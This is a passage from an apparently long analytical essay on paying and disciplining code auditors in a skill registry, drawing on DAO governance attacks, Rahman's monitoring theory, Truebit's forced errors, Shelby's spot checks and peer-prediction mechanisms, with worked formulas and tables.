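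Rational auditors might try to discipline each other without fines. In a conference version under the same title, Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024) consider a tit-for-tat arrangement in which rational validators respond to free-riding by halting the chain for several blocks, so that free-riders lose their rewards. Byzantine validators could undermine this arrangement by posing as free-riders to trigger the punishment whenever they liked.

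### Is it reasonable to expect some honest auditors?

Reynouard and colleagues think most users of real blockchains are honest. They count as honest both people who choose to follow the rules for the common good and people who are unable to change the software they run. Many auditors may be honest in this sense. If a registry supplied software that inspected each skill and reported the result, some auditors would run it unchanged even if skipping the inspection paid slightly more. Their votes would be only as accurate as the software, and they would all make the same mistakes.

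Reputation outside the game can also keep people honest. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, point out that many delegates, who vote on behalf of other DAO members, are publicly known. A delegate who takes a bribe risks losing their reputation and future income, and might face criminal charges. Anonymous auditors with new accounts risk much less.

Some evidence suggests that honest voters turn out when someone warns them of an attack. In November 2023, an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance and proposed to take over the contract that held its assets. One of the project's founders called on members to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. Six days later, a second attacker tried again with more tokens, and the opposing votes fell short. Members had already proposed locking the assets away permanently, and that threat helped them negotiate a settlement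 of about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the first proposal's defeat to luck, because the attacker had bought too few tokens.

These examples make it reasonable to assume that a few auditors are honest, but not that honest auditors hold most of the votes on every panel. The share of honest auditors may also shrink over time. In Ethereum simulations by Homoliak and colleagues, validators that skipped checks consistently earned more than honest ones, which gives the honest ones a reason to skip checks too.

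### The Tornado Cash vote

On 20 May 2023, the members of the DAO behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, approved a proposal that let an attacker take control. The attacker had bought voting tokens and copied a proposal that the members had accepted earlier, adding a function that could destroy the new proposal's code. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, its close resemblance to the earlier proposal persuaded the community to approve it.

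After the vote, the attacker used the function to delete the approved code and replace it with malicious code. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reports that the new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 legitimate ones. The attacker took 483,000 tokens, and Fortune (2023) put the loss at more than $1 million. Later that week, the attacker proposed returning control to the members, and the proposal passed.

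Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, writes that many who voted for the first proposal overlooked the added function. Reading the code could have revealed the self-destruct function, which did not belong in a copy of the earlier proposal, but not the malicious instructions, which the attacker added only after the vote. An auditor comparing the two versions would have had good reason to vote "unsafe".

A vote at another DAO, Pepe Cash, is a clearer example of people approving code they had not checked. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal there that also imitated an earlier, legitimate one. Its text promised to move tokens to a named marketing wallet, but its code sent them to an address the proposer controlled. This discrepancy was visible throughout the vote.

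Such cases are rare among proposals but common among successful attacks. Cai and colleagues examined more than 10,000 proposals that DAOs had carried out and found that 69, a little under 0.7%, were clearly malicious, which is close to the malicious share in ClawHub's April snapshot. They judged that a mismatch between description and code was central to 26 of 33 documented attacks on DAOs, which together cost about $201 million.

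Unlike SIGIL's auditors, these voters stood to lose from a successful attack, because it would lower the value of their tokens. The price of Tornado Cash's token fell from $7.30 to as little as $3.75 within about a day, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023). That risk was not enough to make the voters check the code carefully. A voter with few tokens was unlikely to change the result but would have had to do all the work of reading the code.

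Professional reviewers could read the proposals instead, but Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the auditing company CertiK, told Fortune that auditing every proposal would be slow and expensive and was not standard practice. SoS-VO's *Malicious Code in Tornado Cash Governance Proposal Puts User Funds at Risk* describes another Tornado Cash proposal, made after the attack, whose hidden code leaked users' deposit data for nearly two months.

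An honest majority among a DAO's owners is little protection when few of them vote, and an attacker can sometimes test beforehand whether anyone is paying attention. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an attack on Synthetify, a DAO that had been inactive for months. The attacker submitted more than 20 spam proposals over two months and saw that nobody else voted on them. In October 2023, the attacker submitted a proposal containing code to withdraw the DAO's funds, and it passed unopposed. Turnout was low even in the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, which included some of the largest. On average, only 5% of all tokens were used in recent votes.

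## Can auditors be kept honest by checks with known answers?

An auditor whose pay depends on the consensus verdict has to guess how the other auditors will vote. That guess doesn't matter for submissions whose ground truth the registry already knows, such as malicious code the registry wrote itself.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) develops this idea into a general theory. The 2010 draft opens with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. Only Bob knows whether he did the sums. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob will make whichever report earns the bonus without doing the sums. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to do the sums.

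In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can then be sure of his wage only by counting the money. Similarly, the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of bombs onto baggage inspectors' screens.

In the formal version, an owner secretly tells a worker, Friday, to work or to shirk, and a monitor, Robinson, reports what Friday did. Monitoring costs Robinson 1. If the owner orders shirking with probability *t*, he pays Robinson 1/(1 − *t*) for correctly reporting work and 1/*t* for correctly reporting shirking. When *t* is 1%, those payments are 1.01 and 100. Always guessing "work" or always guessing "shirk" earns 1 on average. Monitoring earns 2 on average and costs 1, so Robinson is indifferent between monitoring and guessing, and slightly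 higher pay would make him prefer monitoring.

SIGIL pays the same reward for either correct vote, so a lazy auditor collects about 99% of the available rewards. Under Rahman's rule, guessing the common answer has no advantage, and the owner doesn't need to slash the auditor. However, the payment for a catch grows without limit as *t* shrinks.

Rahman acknowledges that the contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner ordered. Under the contract, Bob also loses his wage if he reports a waiter for robbing the till on a night when Ann took nothing. This never happens in Rahman's equilibrium, where the workers obey. The problem matters more for a registry than for a restaurant, because a registry receives real malware as well as the malware it plants as a test.

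### How many flaws does a registry have to plant?

Suppose a registry pays *R* for a correct vote and slashes *S* for a wrong one. It plants flaws in a share *t* of submissions, and everything else is benign. The earlier comparison between an auditor who inspects and a lazy one still applies, with *t* in place of the malicious share *m*. If an inspection always reveals the truth, it is worthwhile when

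*t* > *c* / (*R* + *S*).

If an inspection costs a tenth of the reward and the slash is twice the reward, the threshold is 0.1/3, or about 3.3%. The registry has to plant a flaw in slightly more than one submission in 30. Raising the slash to five times the reward would halve the threshold.

A registry can choose *t* but not *m*. The result also holds whatever the other auditors do, because the registry checks votes on planted flaws against the known answer.

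Planted flaws can even protect an auditor who finds real malware when the rest of the panel is lazy. If the registry plants flaws in 3.3% of submissions, 1% of the others are malicious, and pay on those others still depends on the consensus verdict, an auditor who finds malicious code can't tell whether it was planted, but there is about a 77% chance that it was. An "unsafe" vote therefore earns 0.32*R* on average, while a "safe" vote loses 1.32*R*. If real malware were much more common than planted flaws, the auditor would do better to vote "safe".

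### Truebit's forced errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, designed Truebit, a market for long calculations, to include planted errors. A customer posts a task, a "solver" does it for a fee, and anyone who has put down a deposit may check the answer. Teutsch and Reitwießner reject a flat reward for checking because people could collect it without checking. A bounty for errors also fails if checkers expect to find none. Truebit therefore offers a bounty and forces the solver to submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks, so that there are errors to find.

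The timing has to keep everyone from seeing a forced error coming:

1. The solver commits to a secret random number before taking a task.
2. After doing the calculation, the solver publishes fingerprints of two answers, one right and one wrong. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the answer, but the solver can't change the answer later without being found out.
3. The blockchain's next block supplies a second random number. Together, the two numbers determine whether the error is forced, and so which fingerprint the solver must put forward.
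4. Checkers decide whether to challenge before the solver reveals the secret number.

If someone challenges a forced error, the solver reveals the right answer too, so the customer still gets what they paid for.

Checkers earn money only when they find errors, so the jackpot for catching a forced error has to cover the cost of about a thousand checks. If a check costs $1, the jackpot must be at least $1,000. Each additional challenger halves the amount each one receives, so two get half the jackpot each and three get a quarter each. One person therefore gains nothing by posing as several checkers.

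But Teutsch and Reitwießner also expect solvers to challenge their own forced errors. An outside checker would then get at most half the jackpot, so the jackpot would have to be about $2,000 to cover a $1 check. Because they cap the jackpot at a third of the fund that pays it, the fund would need at least $6,000. Customers keep the fund filled by paying a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation. They call the attraction of forced errors the system's "Achilles' heel" because such a large jackpot also gives people a reason to try to steal it.

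### Making validators show their results

Mamageishvili and Felten consider a similar remedy for rollups, in which the designer posts false claims. In their earlier example, a check costs $1, the deposit is $1 million and the stake is $100,000, so checking is better than idling if the designer posts slightly more than nine false claims in every ten million. The designer loses the $1 million deposit each time the checker catches one, which averages about 91 cents per claim. That is slightly less than the cost of a check, so the designer would have to raise the rate to one in a million or add a small fee. The checker then checks every time, and a real cheat never succeeds.

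Their other remedy needs no false claims. Validators sometimes have to post a short message, and they must do the calculation to find out whether they have to. The party making the claim publishes a random challenge along with the input. Each validator feeds the challenge, their own secret key and the result of the calculation into a function that produces an unpredictable number. If the number is below a threshold, the validator must post the message. A validator who responds wrongly can lose their stake.

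Let *P* be the probability of having to post, *R* the payment for posting correctly and *S* the stake lost for failing to. Ignoring the small cost of posting, checking at cost *c* is better than idling if *P* > *c*/(*R* + *S*), which is the same formula as for planting. The validator's expected payment must also cover the cost of checking, which requires *P* > *c*/*R*, and compensate for the money tied up in the stake. With a $1 check, a $100 payment and a $100,000 stake, a posting rate of one in 100,000 is roughly enough to discourage idling, but the job is worth taking only if the rate is above one in 100.

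The scheme depends on the result being hard to guess. An auditor can guess "safe" without opening the file, so a registry would have to ask for something the auditor can learn only by reading it. The registry could hide a harmless marker in each submission. Rahman suggests something similar, that Friday could change the colour of his socks instead of shirking. But an auditor might search for the marker and ignore the rest of the code.

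### Spot checks in the Shelby storage network

A registry can also check auditors' reports after the fact. *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY* (Crystal, Goren and Kominers, 2025) gives the most complete analysis of this approach. Shelby is a storage network proposed by Aptos Labs, where Goren works, and Jump Crypto. It pays independent providers to store pieces of users' files. Each provider also audits others by asking them for cryptographic proof that they still hold a randomly chosen piece.

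Each auditor reports a pass or a fail, and a provider receives its storage payment if more than half of its auditors report a pass. The auditor earns *R* for each reported pass and nothing for a fail. This sounds like an invitation to report passes without looking, and Crystal and colleagues prove that it would be one if the network relied on peer audits alone:

- Reporting a pass always earns *R* more than reporting a fail, so everyone reports passes.
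- Since the report is the same either way, nobody pays to audit.
- Since everyone passes, nobody pays to store anything.

The only equilibrium in which nobody randomises is therefore one where every provider stores nothing, audits nothing and vouches for everyone else, and all of them collect full pay.

Shelby's remedy is a spot check. With probability *v*, an auditor who reported a pass must give the blockchain the proof behind it, and is slashed *S* if they can't. The blockchain can check the proof with certainty, so no vote is needed.

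To see how large the slash must be, suppose all providers store their data but a proof turns out faulty with a small probability *ε*, because of a hardware fault or a delay. An auditor who checks earns (1 − *ε*)*R* − *c*. One who reports a pass without checking earns the same reward on the good proofs and saves *c*, but on the faulty ones gets *R* if there is no spot check and loses *S* if there is. That averages

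(1 − *ε*)*R* + *ε*[(1 − *v*)*R* − *vS*].

Checking is at least as good if

*S* ≥ ((1 − *v*)/*v*) × *R* + *c* / (*εv*).

The first term makes it unprofitable to pass a proof known to be faulty, and the second makes it worthwhile to check whether a proof is faulty. Crystal and colleagues prove that if this condition holds, *R* is at least *c*/(1 − *ε*), and payments for storage cover its cost, then the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to be honest. They don't need to assume an honest majority, because a provider who stores nothing will fail its audits and lose its storage payment.

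Their estimates for Shelby are an audit cost of $0.0000001, a reward of $0.0000005, a spot-check rate of one in 5,000 and a slash of at least $1,000. A false pass earns a tiny reward and risks an average loss of 20 cents, so they conclude that honesty wins by a factor of 400,000. This comparison covers only the first term, for auditors who know that the proof is bad. The full condition depends heavily on the error rate:

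| Share of honest proofs that are faulty | Smallest slash that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 |
| 1 in a million | $500 |
| 1 in 100 million | $50,000 |

A $1,000 slash is enough as long as at least one proof in two million is faulty. Real networks probably fail more often than that, so Shelby looks safe on these numbers. But the required slash grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Crystal and colleagues say the margin holds even with error rates as high as 1%, but a high error rate makes this condition easier to meet.

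The natural errors serve the same purpose as planted flaws. They give auditors something to find even when providers are honest, which is why the theorem behind the verifier's dilemma does not apply to Shelby. Planting faulty proofs at a fixed rate would be safer than relying on faults that engineers are trying to eliminate.

### What can a coalition of providers gain?

Crystal and colleagues also consider groups of fewer than half the providers. If the members can bind themselves to a joint plan, they can skip auditing each other and supply the proofs later if a spot check requires them. They still have to store their data, because providers outside the group hold most of the votes on whether each member passes. The group's total gain is at most the cost of one audit times the square of the group's size. For 40 providers at Shelby's audit cost, that is less than a fiftieth of a cent per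 round of audits.

Crystal and colleagues prove that no joint deviation makes all the members better off if they can't bind themselves. An auditor who skipped the check would have to rely on a colleague to supply the proof later, and the colleague has no strict incentive to do so. This argument is fairly weak, because supplying a proof takes almost no effort and the two will meet again in the next round, while the model covers only a single round.

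A small rule change would close the gap by requiring auditors to submit, with their reports, a cryptographic fingerprint of all the proofs they had received. A proof produced later would not match the fingerprint, so skipping an audit would be risky even within a tightly bound group. None of these results covers a group with half or more of the providers. They also all treat each provider as a separate player, so other defences would be needed against Sybil identities.

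### Why a verdict on code is harder to spot-check

An honest auditor in Shelby can never lose money in a spot check, because anyone who reports a pass after checking has a valid proof. The network can therefore set the slashing penalty arbitrarily high. But a registry that spot-checks a "safe" vote can only compare it with another opinion.

Suppose a registry adopts Shelby's rules, with a $10 audit cost and a $100 reward. If 1% of submissions are malicious and the registry spot-checks one "safe" vote in ten, the formula requires a slash of at least $10,900. Before any mistaken slashes, an honest auditor earns an average of $89 per submission. If the registry used the best detector in Yang and colleagues' tests for its spot checks, false alarms on benign code would cost that auditor about $69 of the $89. A careful human checker would make fewer mistakes but cost more.

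Planted flaws avoid this problem because the registry knows the answer, but they have to look like real attacks. This is easy in Truebit, where checkers see only a fingerprint of the answer and any wrong answer works. But a planted skill needs a believable purpose, author and history. If planted skills tend to come from new accounts or send data to the same few servers, auditors can screen for those signs and approve everything else unread. Basing planted skills on recent attacks would also train auditors to look for those attacks rather than new ones.

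Planted skills also have to be harmless. If a panel approves one, the registry must withdraw it before anyone installs it. The malicious part has to look functional without doing damage, for example by uploading files to a server that the registry controls. Because slashing an auditor reveals the plant, the registry will need a steady supply of new planted skills. Their writers will know which submissions are tests and could sell that information to auditors, just as Friday could tip off Robinson.

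### How many planted flaws do people find?

The 3.3% planting rate assumes that anyone who inspects will find the flaw. If an inspection finds it with probability *λ*, inspecting changes the outcome less often, and the threshold becomes

*t* > *c* / (*λ*(*R* + *S*)).

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) provides some estimates of *λ*. In the study, 150 people, most of them professional developers, reviewed a code change containing two planted weaknesses. The code wrote sensitive data to a log through an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. Of the 33 reviewers who had no special instructions, 3% found the first weakness and 21% found the second. Of the 41 asked to focus on security, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference, even when it covered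 only items relevant to the change.

The instructed reviewers had eight times the odds of finding a weakness, which Braz and colleagues describe as being eight times more likely to find one. The share who found the password weakness roughly tripled. That is still a large effect for one instruction, and it suggests that planted flaws could help partly by leading auditors to expect flaws.

Reviewers did worse with specialised code. In *Defying the Odds*, Andreina, Giesen and colleagues (2024) paid 35 developers $50 each to review a small program for the blockchain Solana, without mentioning security. Each of its three files contained a different type of vulnerability. Only seven developers found any of them, and nobody found all of them. Four noticed that the program failed to check for a user's signature, and two noticed that it would call any outside program a user supplied. Twenty-nine of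 the 35 would have released at least one vulnerable file. Developers with more experience reviewing Solana code did not find more vulnerabilities.

The table gives the planting rate needed at each detection rate, still assuming that an inspection costs a tenth of the reward and the slash is twice the reward.

| Planted flaw | Study | Reviewers who found it | Planting rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
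| Weak password protection, security focus | Braz and colleagues | 61% | 5.5% |
| Sensitive data in a log, security focus | Braz and colleagues | 46% | 7.2% |
| Weak password protection, no instructions | Braz and colleagues | 21% | 16% |
| Missing signature check | Andreina and colleagues | 11% | 29% |
| Call to an unverified program | Andreina and colleagues | 6% | 58% |
| Sensitive data in a log, no instructions | Braz and colleagues | 3% | Impossible |

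These rates may be too pessimistic, because none of the reviewers stood to lose money by missing a flaw. On the other hand, the flaws imitated honest mistakes, and deliberately disguised code would be harder to spot. False alarms also raise the required rate. With the best detector's error rates and the same costs, the registry would have to plant flaws in nearly 10% of submissions.

Of the 55 people who completed the Solana study, Andreina and colleagues discarded 20 as spammers or bots. One had pasted in a passage about databases that had nothing to do with the code, and another had reviewed all three files in a minute and a half. The researchers identified 16 of the 20 before paying them, partly because the task required written comments and not just a vote.

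### When is a stake enough?

If planted flaws are rare or hard to find, the slash needed to motivate auditors may exceed any stake they could afford. The threat of losing future income can make up the difference. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, calculates how much of the incentive must come from each. The model concerns networks that pay providers for services such as storage or wireless coverage, and it assumes that the networks' auditors are truthful. The same reasoning applies to an auditor if planted flaws replace the audits.

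In each period, a provider passes or fails. A failure costs them *S* and moves them to probation, where they earn less. The temptation to cheat depends on what Qazi calls the deterrence ratio, Γ. This is the gain from cheating divided by how much cheating raises the chance of failing, for whichever form of cheating is hardest to deter. Honesty is the best choice in every period if and only if

*S* + *δ*Φ ≥ Γ,

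where Φ is the smallest loss of future earnings that a failure can cause and *δ*, a number below 1, discounts the future. Halving the frequency of audits doubles Γ.

A lazy auditor gains *c* and raises its chance of failing by *tλ*, so Γ is *c*/(*tλ*). A failure also forfeits the reward, so the penalties together must satisfy *R* + *S* + *δ*Φ ≥ *c*/(*tλ*). Without reputation, this reduces to the planting formula.

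If one submission in 30 contains a plant and auditors find every plant, Γ is 3*R*, which a slash of 2*R* and the lost reward just cover. If they find only 11% of the plants, as with the missing signature check, Γ rises to about 26*R*, and reputation has to supply the remaining 23*R* or so. SIGIL's reputation system falls far short of that for its best-paid auditors. Ignoring decay, a top-rated auditor who loses 30 points regains them with two good votes and loses less than 0.05*R* in pay in the meantime.

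Qazi distinguishes three situations. When providers can prove their work cryptographically, as in storage, cheating is easy to detect and a modest stake is enough. When the network has to rely on witnesses, for instance to confirm a device's location, it needs both stake and reputation. When it can only sample the output, as with much computing work, the stake required is often unaffordable and the network has to rely mainly on reputation. Code auditing seems closest to the third situation.

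Relying on reputation is expensive because providers must be paid enough to fear losing their pay. In Qazi's numerical example, Γ is 20, honest work costs 10 per period, a provider could earn 2 elsewhere, and the largest possible stake is 10. The network must pay providers 13.5 on probation and about 24 in good standing, for an average of 23.5. These payments include compensation for tying up the stake and for the risk of mistaken slashes. If providers could stake 20, a flat payment of 15 would be enough.

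As in SIGIL, an auditor could escape the punishment by taking a cheap new identity. Qazi therefore requires the cost of re-entry, including a new stake, to be at least as large as the benefit of escaping probation. In the version with a single probation level, which Qazi shows is the cheapest, the slash must cover at least half of Γ if new identities are free and locking up the old stake costs nothing. Reputation can supply only the rest. Entry fees or low starting pay would let a registry rely more on reputation, but they would impose the cost on honest newcomers that Friedman and Resnick describe.

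If cheating doesn't raise an auditor's chance of failing, no stake or reputation loss can deter it. This is the case in a registry with no planted test cases and no malware. Qazi's proof applies only to rules based on a pass or a fail, so a registry might do better by collecting more than a vote, such as the written comments that exposed the spammers in the Solana study.

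## Can auditors be paid fairly when the truth is never known?

When a registry has no known answer to check an auditor's vote against, it can only compare the vote with other auditors' votes. Peer prediction does this statistically, paying an auditor according to how well their vote predicts another auditor's rather than simply for matching it.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the method for product reviews and similar ratings in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). Their example is an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so the buyer will keep quiet about it if the site pays reviewers for agreeing. An auditor who finds something wrong in a registry of mostly benign code has the same incentive to keep quiet if auditors are paid for agreeing.

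### Turning a vote into a forecast

Suppose 1% of skills are malicious, and an inspection comes out "unsafe" for 90% of malicious skills and 5% of benign ones. Two auditors inspect the same skill independently. Each gets "unsafe" with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.85%, and both do with probability 0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.05², or 1.06%. An auditor whose inspection comes out "unsafe" therefore expects the other to agree only 18% of the time (1.06/5.85). If the registry pays for agreement, this auditor should vote "safe". An auditor whose inspection comes out "safe" should vote "safe" too, so auditors gain nothing by inspecting.

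As a remedy, Miller and colleagues have the registry convert each vote into a forecast of the other auditor's vote. Here, an "unsafe" vote becomes a forecast that the other auditor will vote "unsafe" with probability 18.1%, and a "safe" vote lowers that probability to 5.1%. The registry then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they state the true probabilities. The score under one such rule is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened.

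| | Other auditor votes "unsafe" | Other auditor votes "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor votes "unsafe"** | ln 0.181 = −1.71 | ln 0.819 = −0.20 |
| **Auditor votes "safe"** | ln 0.051 = −2.98 | ln 0.949 = −0.05 |

An auditor whose inspection came out "unsafe" averages −0.47 by voting "unsafe" (0.181 × (−1.71) + 0.819 × (−0.20)) and −0.58 by voting "safe". An auditor who found nothing averages −0.20 by voting "safe" and −0.28 by voting "unsafe". Voting honestly is better in both cases, and auditors don't have to do the arithmetic themselves as long as they trust the registry to do it.

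The registry can add a constant so that nobody's pay is negative, and multiply the scores until inspecting is worth its cost. When malicious code is rare, the multiplier has to be very large. Over all skills, an honest auditor's score averages −0.217 and a lazy one's averages −0.223. For that difference to cover a $10 inspection, each point has to be worth about $1,575. The pay is then fair only on average, because an auditor who votes "safe" earns about $4,600 less if the other auditor votes "unsafe" than if both vote "safe". Honest auditors of good code lose this amount 5% of the time because of the other auditor's false alarms.

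The registry also has to know the malicious share and the error rates, and the auditors have to accept its figures. An auditor's observation must also help predict the report used to score them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a proposal for eliciting honest grades that did not meet this condition. Its score was independent of what the grader had seen, so a constant report did at least as well as an honest one.

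### The empty agreement

All of this assumes that the other auditor inspects the code and reports honestly. If the other auditor votes "safe" without looking, a "safe" vote always scores −0.05 and an "unsafe" vote always scores −0.20. Blind approval is therefore an equilibrium under the scoring rule, as it was under SIGIL's payments. It also pays about $260 more per skill than honesty at the scale above, before counting the $10 saved by not inspecting.

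Game theorists call an equilibrium uninformative when the auditors' reports carry no information about the code. Every peer-prediction scheme has at least one such equilibrium, because an auditor gains nothing by basing their report on the code if nobody else does.

Researchers therefore tried to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, even if they couldn't make it the only one. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), one early method does this but requires full knowledge of the probabilities. In another, the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives their own answer and a forecast of everyone else's. This method doesn't require knowing the probabilities, but its guarantee holds only as the number of people judging each item grows without limit. A later version works for small groups, but blind agreement earns the highest possible reward.

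Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved this part of the problem by using many tasks at once. An auditor scores 1 for agreeing with another auditor about a skill, minus the agreement rate expected from how often each of them votes "unsafe" on other skills. Two auditors who always vote "safe" always agree, but their expected agreement rate is also 1, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. In the example above, honest auditors agree 90.4% of the time. Their expected agreement rate is 0.0585² + 0.9415², or 89.0%, so they score about 0.014 on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium in their model pays any auditor more than the one in which everyone makes full effort and reports honestly.

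The gap is again small, so a point has to be worth about $700 to cover a $10 inspection. An honest auditor then gains $77 from each agreement and loses $622 from each disagreement, and disagreements happen on nearly one skill in ten. Someone who can't afford a run of such losses may not care that the pay is right on average. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that the usual guarantees assume people value money in exact proportion to the amount. They define a stronger guarantee that drops this assumption, find that no existing mechanism naturally meets it without strong extra assumptions, and offer a new mechanism that meets it when there are only two possible answers.

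A registry may want more than two labels, for instance to separate malicious skills from risky or suspicious ones. The correlated agreement mechanism, from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), extends the idea by rewarding any pair of reports that occurs together more often than it would by chance. No equilibrium pays more than truth-telling, and auditors who report without looking at the skill earn strictly less. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the designer has to know which pairs of reports are positively correlated, but not how strongly. With enough tasks, the mechanism can estimate this from the reports, though the guarantee is then slightly weaker.

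### Agreeing on something cheaper than the truth

These proofs assume that the only thing an auditor can learn about a submission is the result of a proper inspection. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this is unrealistic. Their main example is students grading each other's essays, where every grader can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance. An auditor can just as easily see a skill's name, age or scanner result.

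Suppose all auditors, without opening any files, vote "unsafe" on skills whose names have an even number of letters, about half of them. They always agree, and the agreement expected by chance is only 50%, so each scores 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, about 35 times what honest auditors score. The registry might get suspicious if auditors rejected half its skills. But if they rejected skills with a feature that only 5.85% have, the same share that honest auditors would reject, they would still score 0.11, nearly eight times the honest average.

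Gao and colleagues prove that no mechanism can rule this out in every setting if it pays only on the basis of the reports and works without knowing the statistics of honest reports. Of any two kinds of information that such a mechanism can elicit, one pays at least as well as the other. If that one is an easily observed feature and the other is the result of a laborious inspection, everyone does better by reporting the feature, because the payments don't depend on which kind takes more effort. For every such mechanism, there is therefore some setting in which everyone is worse off reporting honestly than in an equilibrium where no one makes an effort.

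It is unclear how likely auditors are to find such an equilibrium. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a later summary of the work, says that students in a large class might not settle on the same superficial feature, though several features combined could lead them to similar grades. It describes the experimental evidence as mixed, because people reported truthfully in some studies but colluded on an uninformative equilibrium in another. Auditors can coordinate very easily when a registry shows a scanner's verdict beside every skill.

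### Capture the flag

Zhao and colleagues proved the impossibility theorem behind the verifier's dilemma. They also propose a mechanism, capture-the-flag peer prediction, that combines peer prediction with planted objects. The theorem does not apply to this mechanism because auditors have more than two possible reports and honest submissions sometimes contain something to find.

A submission can be honest, dishonest or one of several types of "flag". A flag is a harmless peculiarity, inserted at a publicly known rate, whose type the auditor should identify. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) introduced the idea and explains why there must be at least two types. If there were only one, an auditor who noticed something odd would report it as a flag without checking that it wasn't an attack. With a second type, an auditor who guesses is wrong half the time and is penalized for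 it.

Auditors' observations are noisy, although in the basic model an honest submission always looks honest. An auditor detects a flag with a known probability and otherwise sees what looks like an honest submission. A dishonest submission can produce any observation, with known probabilities, including some chance that the auditor recognises it as dishonest. The designer uses these probabilities to calculate *b*(*y* | *x*), the probability that another auditor observes *y* when this one has observed *x*, and *b*(*y*), the same probability before this auditor has looked.

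The unknowns are the payments. Let *T*(*z*, *y*) be what an auditor receives for reporting *z* when the other reports *y*, let *c*(*x*) be the cost of an inspection that ends in observation *x*, and let *d* be a safety margin. The payments have to satisfy three sets of conditions:

- Honest work covers its cost. For every *x*, the sum over *y* of *b*(*y* | *x*) × *T*(*x*, *y*) is at least *c*(*x*) + *d*.
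- Truth-telling is best. For every false report *z*, the sum of *b*(*y* | *x*) × *T*(*z*, *y*) is at most *c*(*x*) − *d*, so an auditor who inspects and then lies loses money.
- Guessing earns nothing. For every *z*, the sum of *b*(*y*) × *T*(*z*, *y*) is at most −*d*.

Each condition only multiplies payments by known numbers and adds them up, which makes the problem a linear program. A computer can therefore find payments that meet all the conditions while keeping the largest payment or penalty, *M*, as small as possible. Zhao and colleagues prove that a solution always exists in the basic model.

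They solve one example from the checking of machine-learning work. Half of all submissions carry one of two flags, and an auditor notices a flag half the time. With *d* = 0.2, the payments, in units of a basic checking cost, are as follows.

| Auditor's report | Other reports honest | Other reports flag 1 | Other reports flag 2 | Other reports dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 | −1.08 |
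| **Flag 1** | −1.54 | 6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| **Flag 2** | −1.54 | −4.46 | 6.47 | −1.24 |
| **Dishonest** | −2.20 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 7.40 |

An auditor who reports "honest" is paid 2.096 if the other auditor also reports "honest" and loses 7.164 if the other reports a flag. An auditor who inspects and sees nothing unusual expects the other to see nothing five times in six and each of the two flags one time in 12. Reporting "honest" then earns an average of 5/6 × 2.096 − 1/6 × 7.164, or 0.55, which leaves 0.22 after the inspection cost of 0.33. A lazy auditor who reports "honest" without inspecting meets an honest report only three-quarters of the time, and so averages 3/4 × 2.096 − 1/4 × 7.164, a loss of 0.22. Most of the difference between the two averages arises because the lazy auditor more often incurs the penalty for missing a flag that the other has found.

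With more than two auditors, each is scored against every other and receives the average. One malicious auditor among *n* can then shift anyone's average by at most 2*M*/(*n* − 1), so the incentives survive as long as the number of malicious auditors is no more than

*d* / (2*M*) × (*n* − 1).

In the example, that is 0.2/14.8, or about 1.35% of the other auditors. The formula guarantees no protection against even one malicious auditor unless there are at least 75 auditors in all, so it doesn't help a panel of five. This is a worst-case bound, and a larger margin would improve it up to a point. The same margin also has to cover errors in the assumed probabilities. In the two-auditor example, it is large enough if fewer than about 4.5% of submissions are dishonest, a threshold well above the malicious share in ClawHub's April snapshot.

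All three guarantees hold only if the other auditors act honestly, as Zhao and colleagues state each time. In the payment table, honest work earns an average profit of 0.28. If everyone reports "honest" without looking, each receives 2.10, and anyone who reports something else loses money. If everyone reports "dishonest" every time, which is also an equilibrium, each receives 7.40, about 26 times the honest profit.

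The system could withhold payment when the reports differ too much from the planted rates. But auditors could still earn about 3.2 each without inspecting anything if they used the submissions' names to decide what to report and matched the proportions of honest reports. Gao and colleagues' theorem doesn't formally apply here, because the designer knows the statistics of honest reports, but the same problem arises.

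The existence proof assumes that nobody ever mistakes an honest submission for a dishonest one, but code inspections produce false alarms. A registry could put its own error rates into the linear program, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that the payments would keep working as the malicious share changed.

### Is peer comparison worth adding to spot checks?

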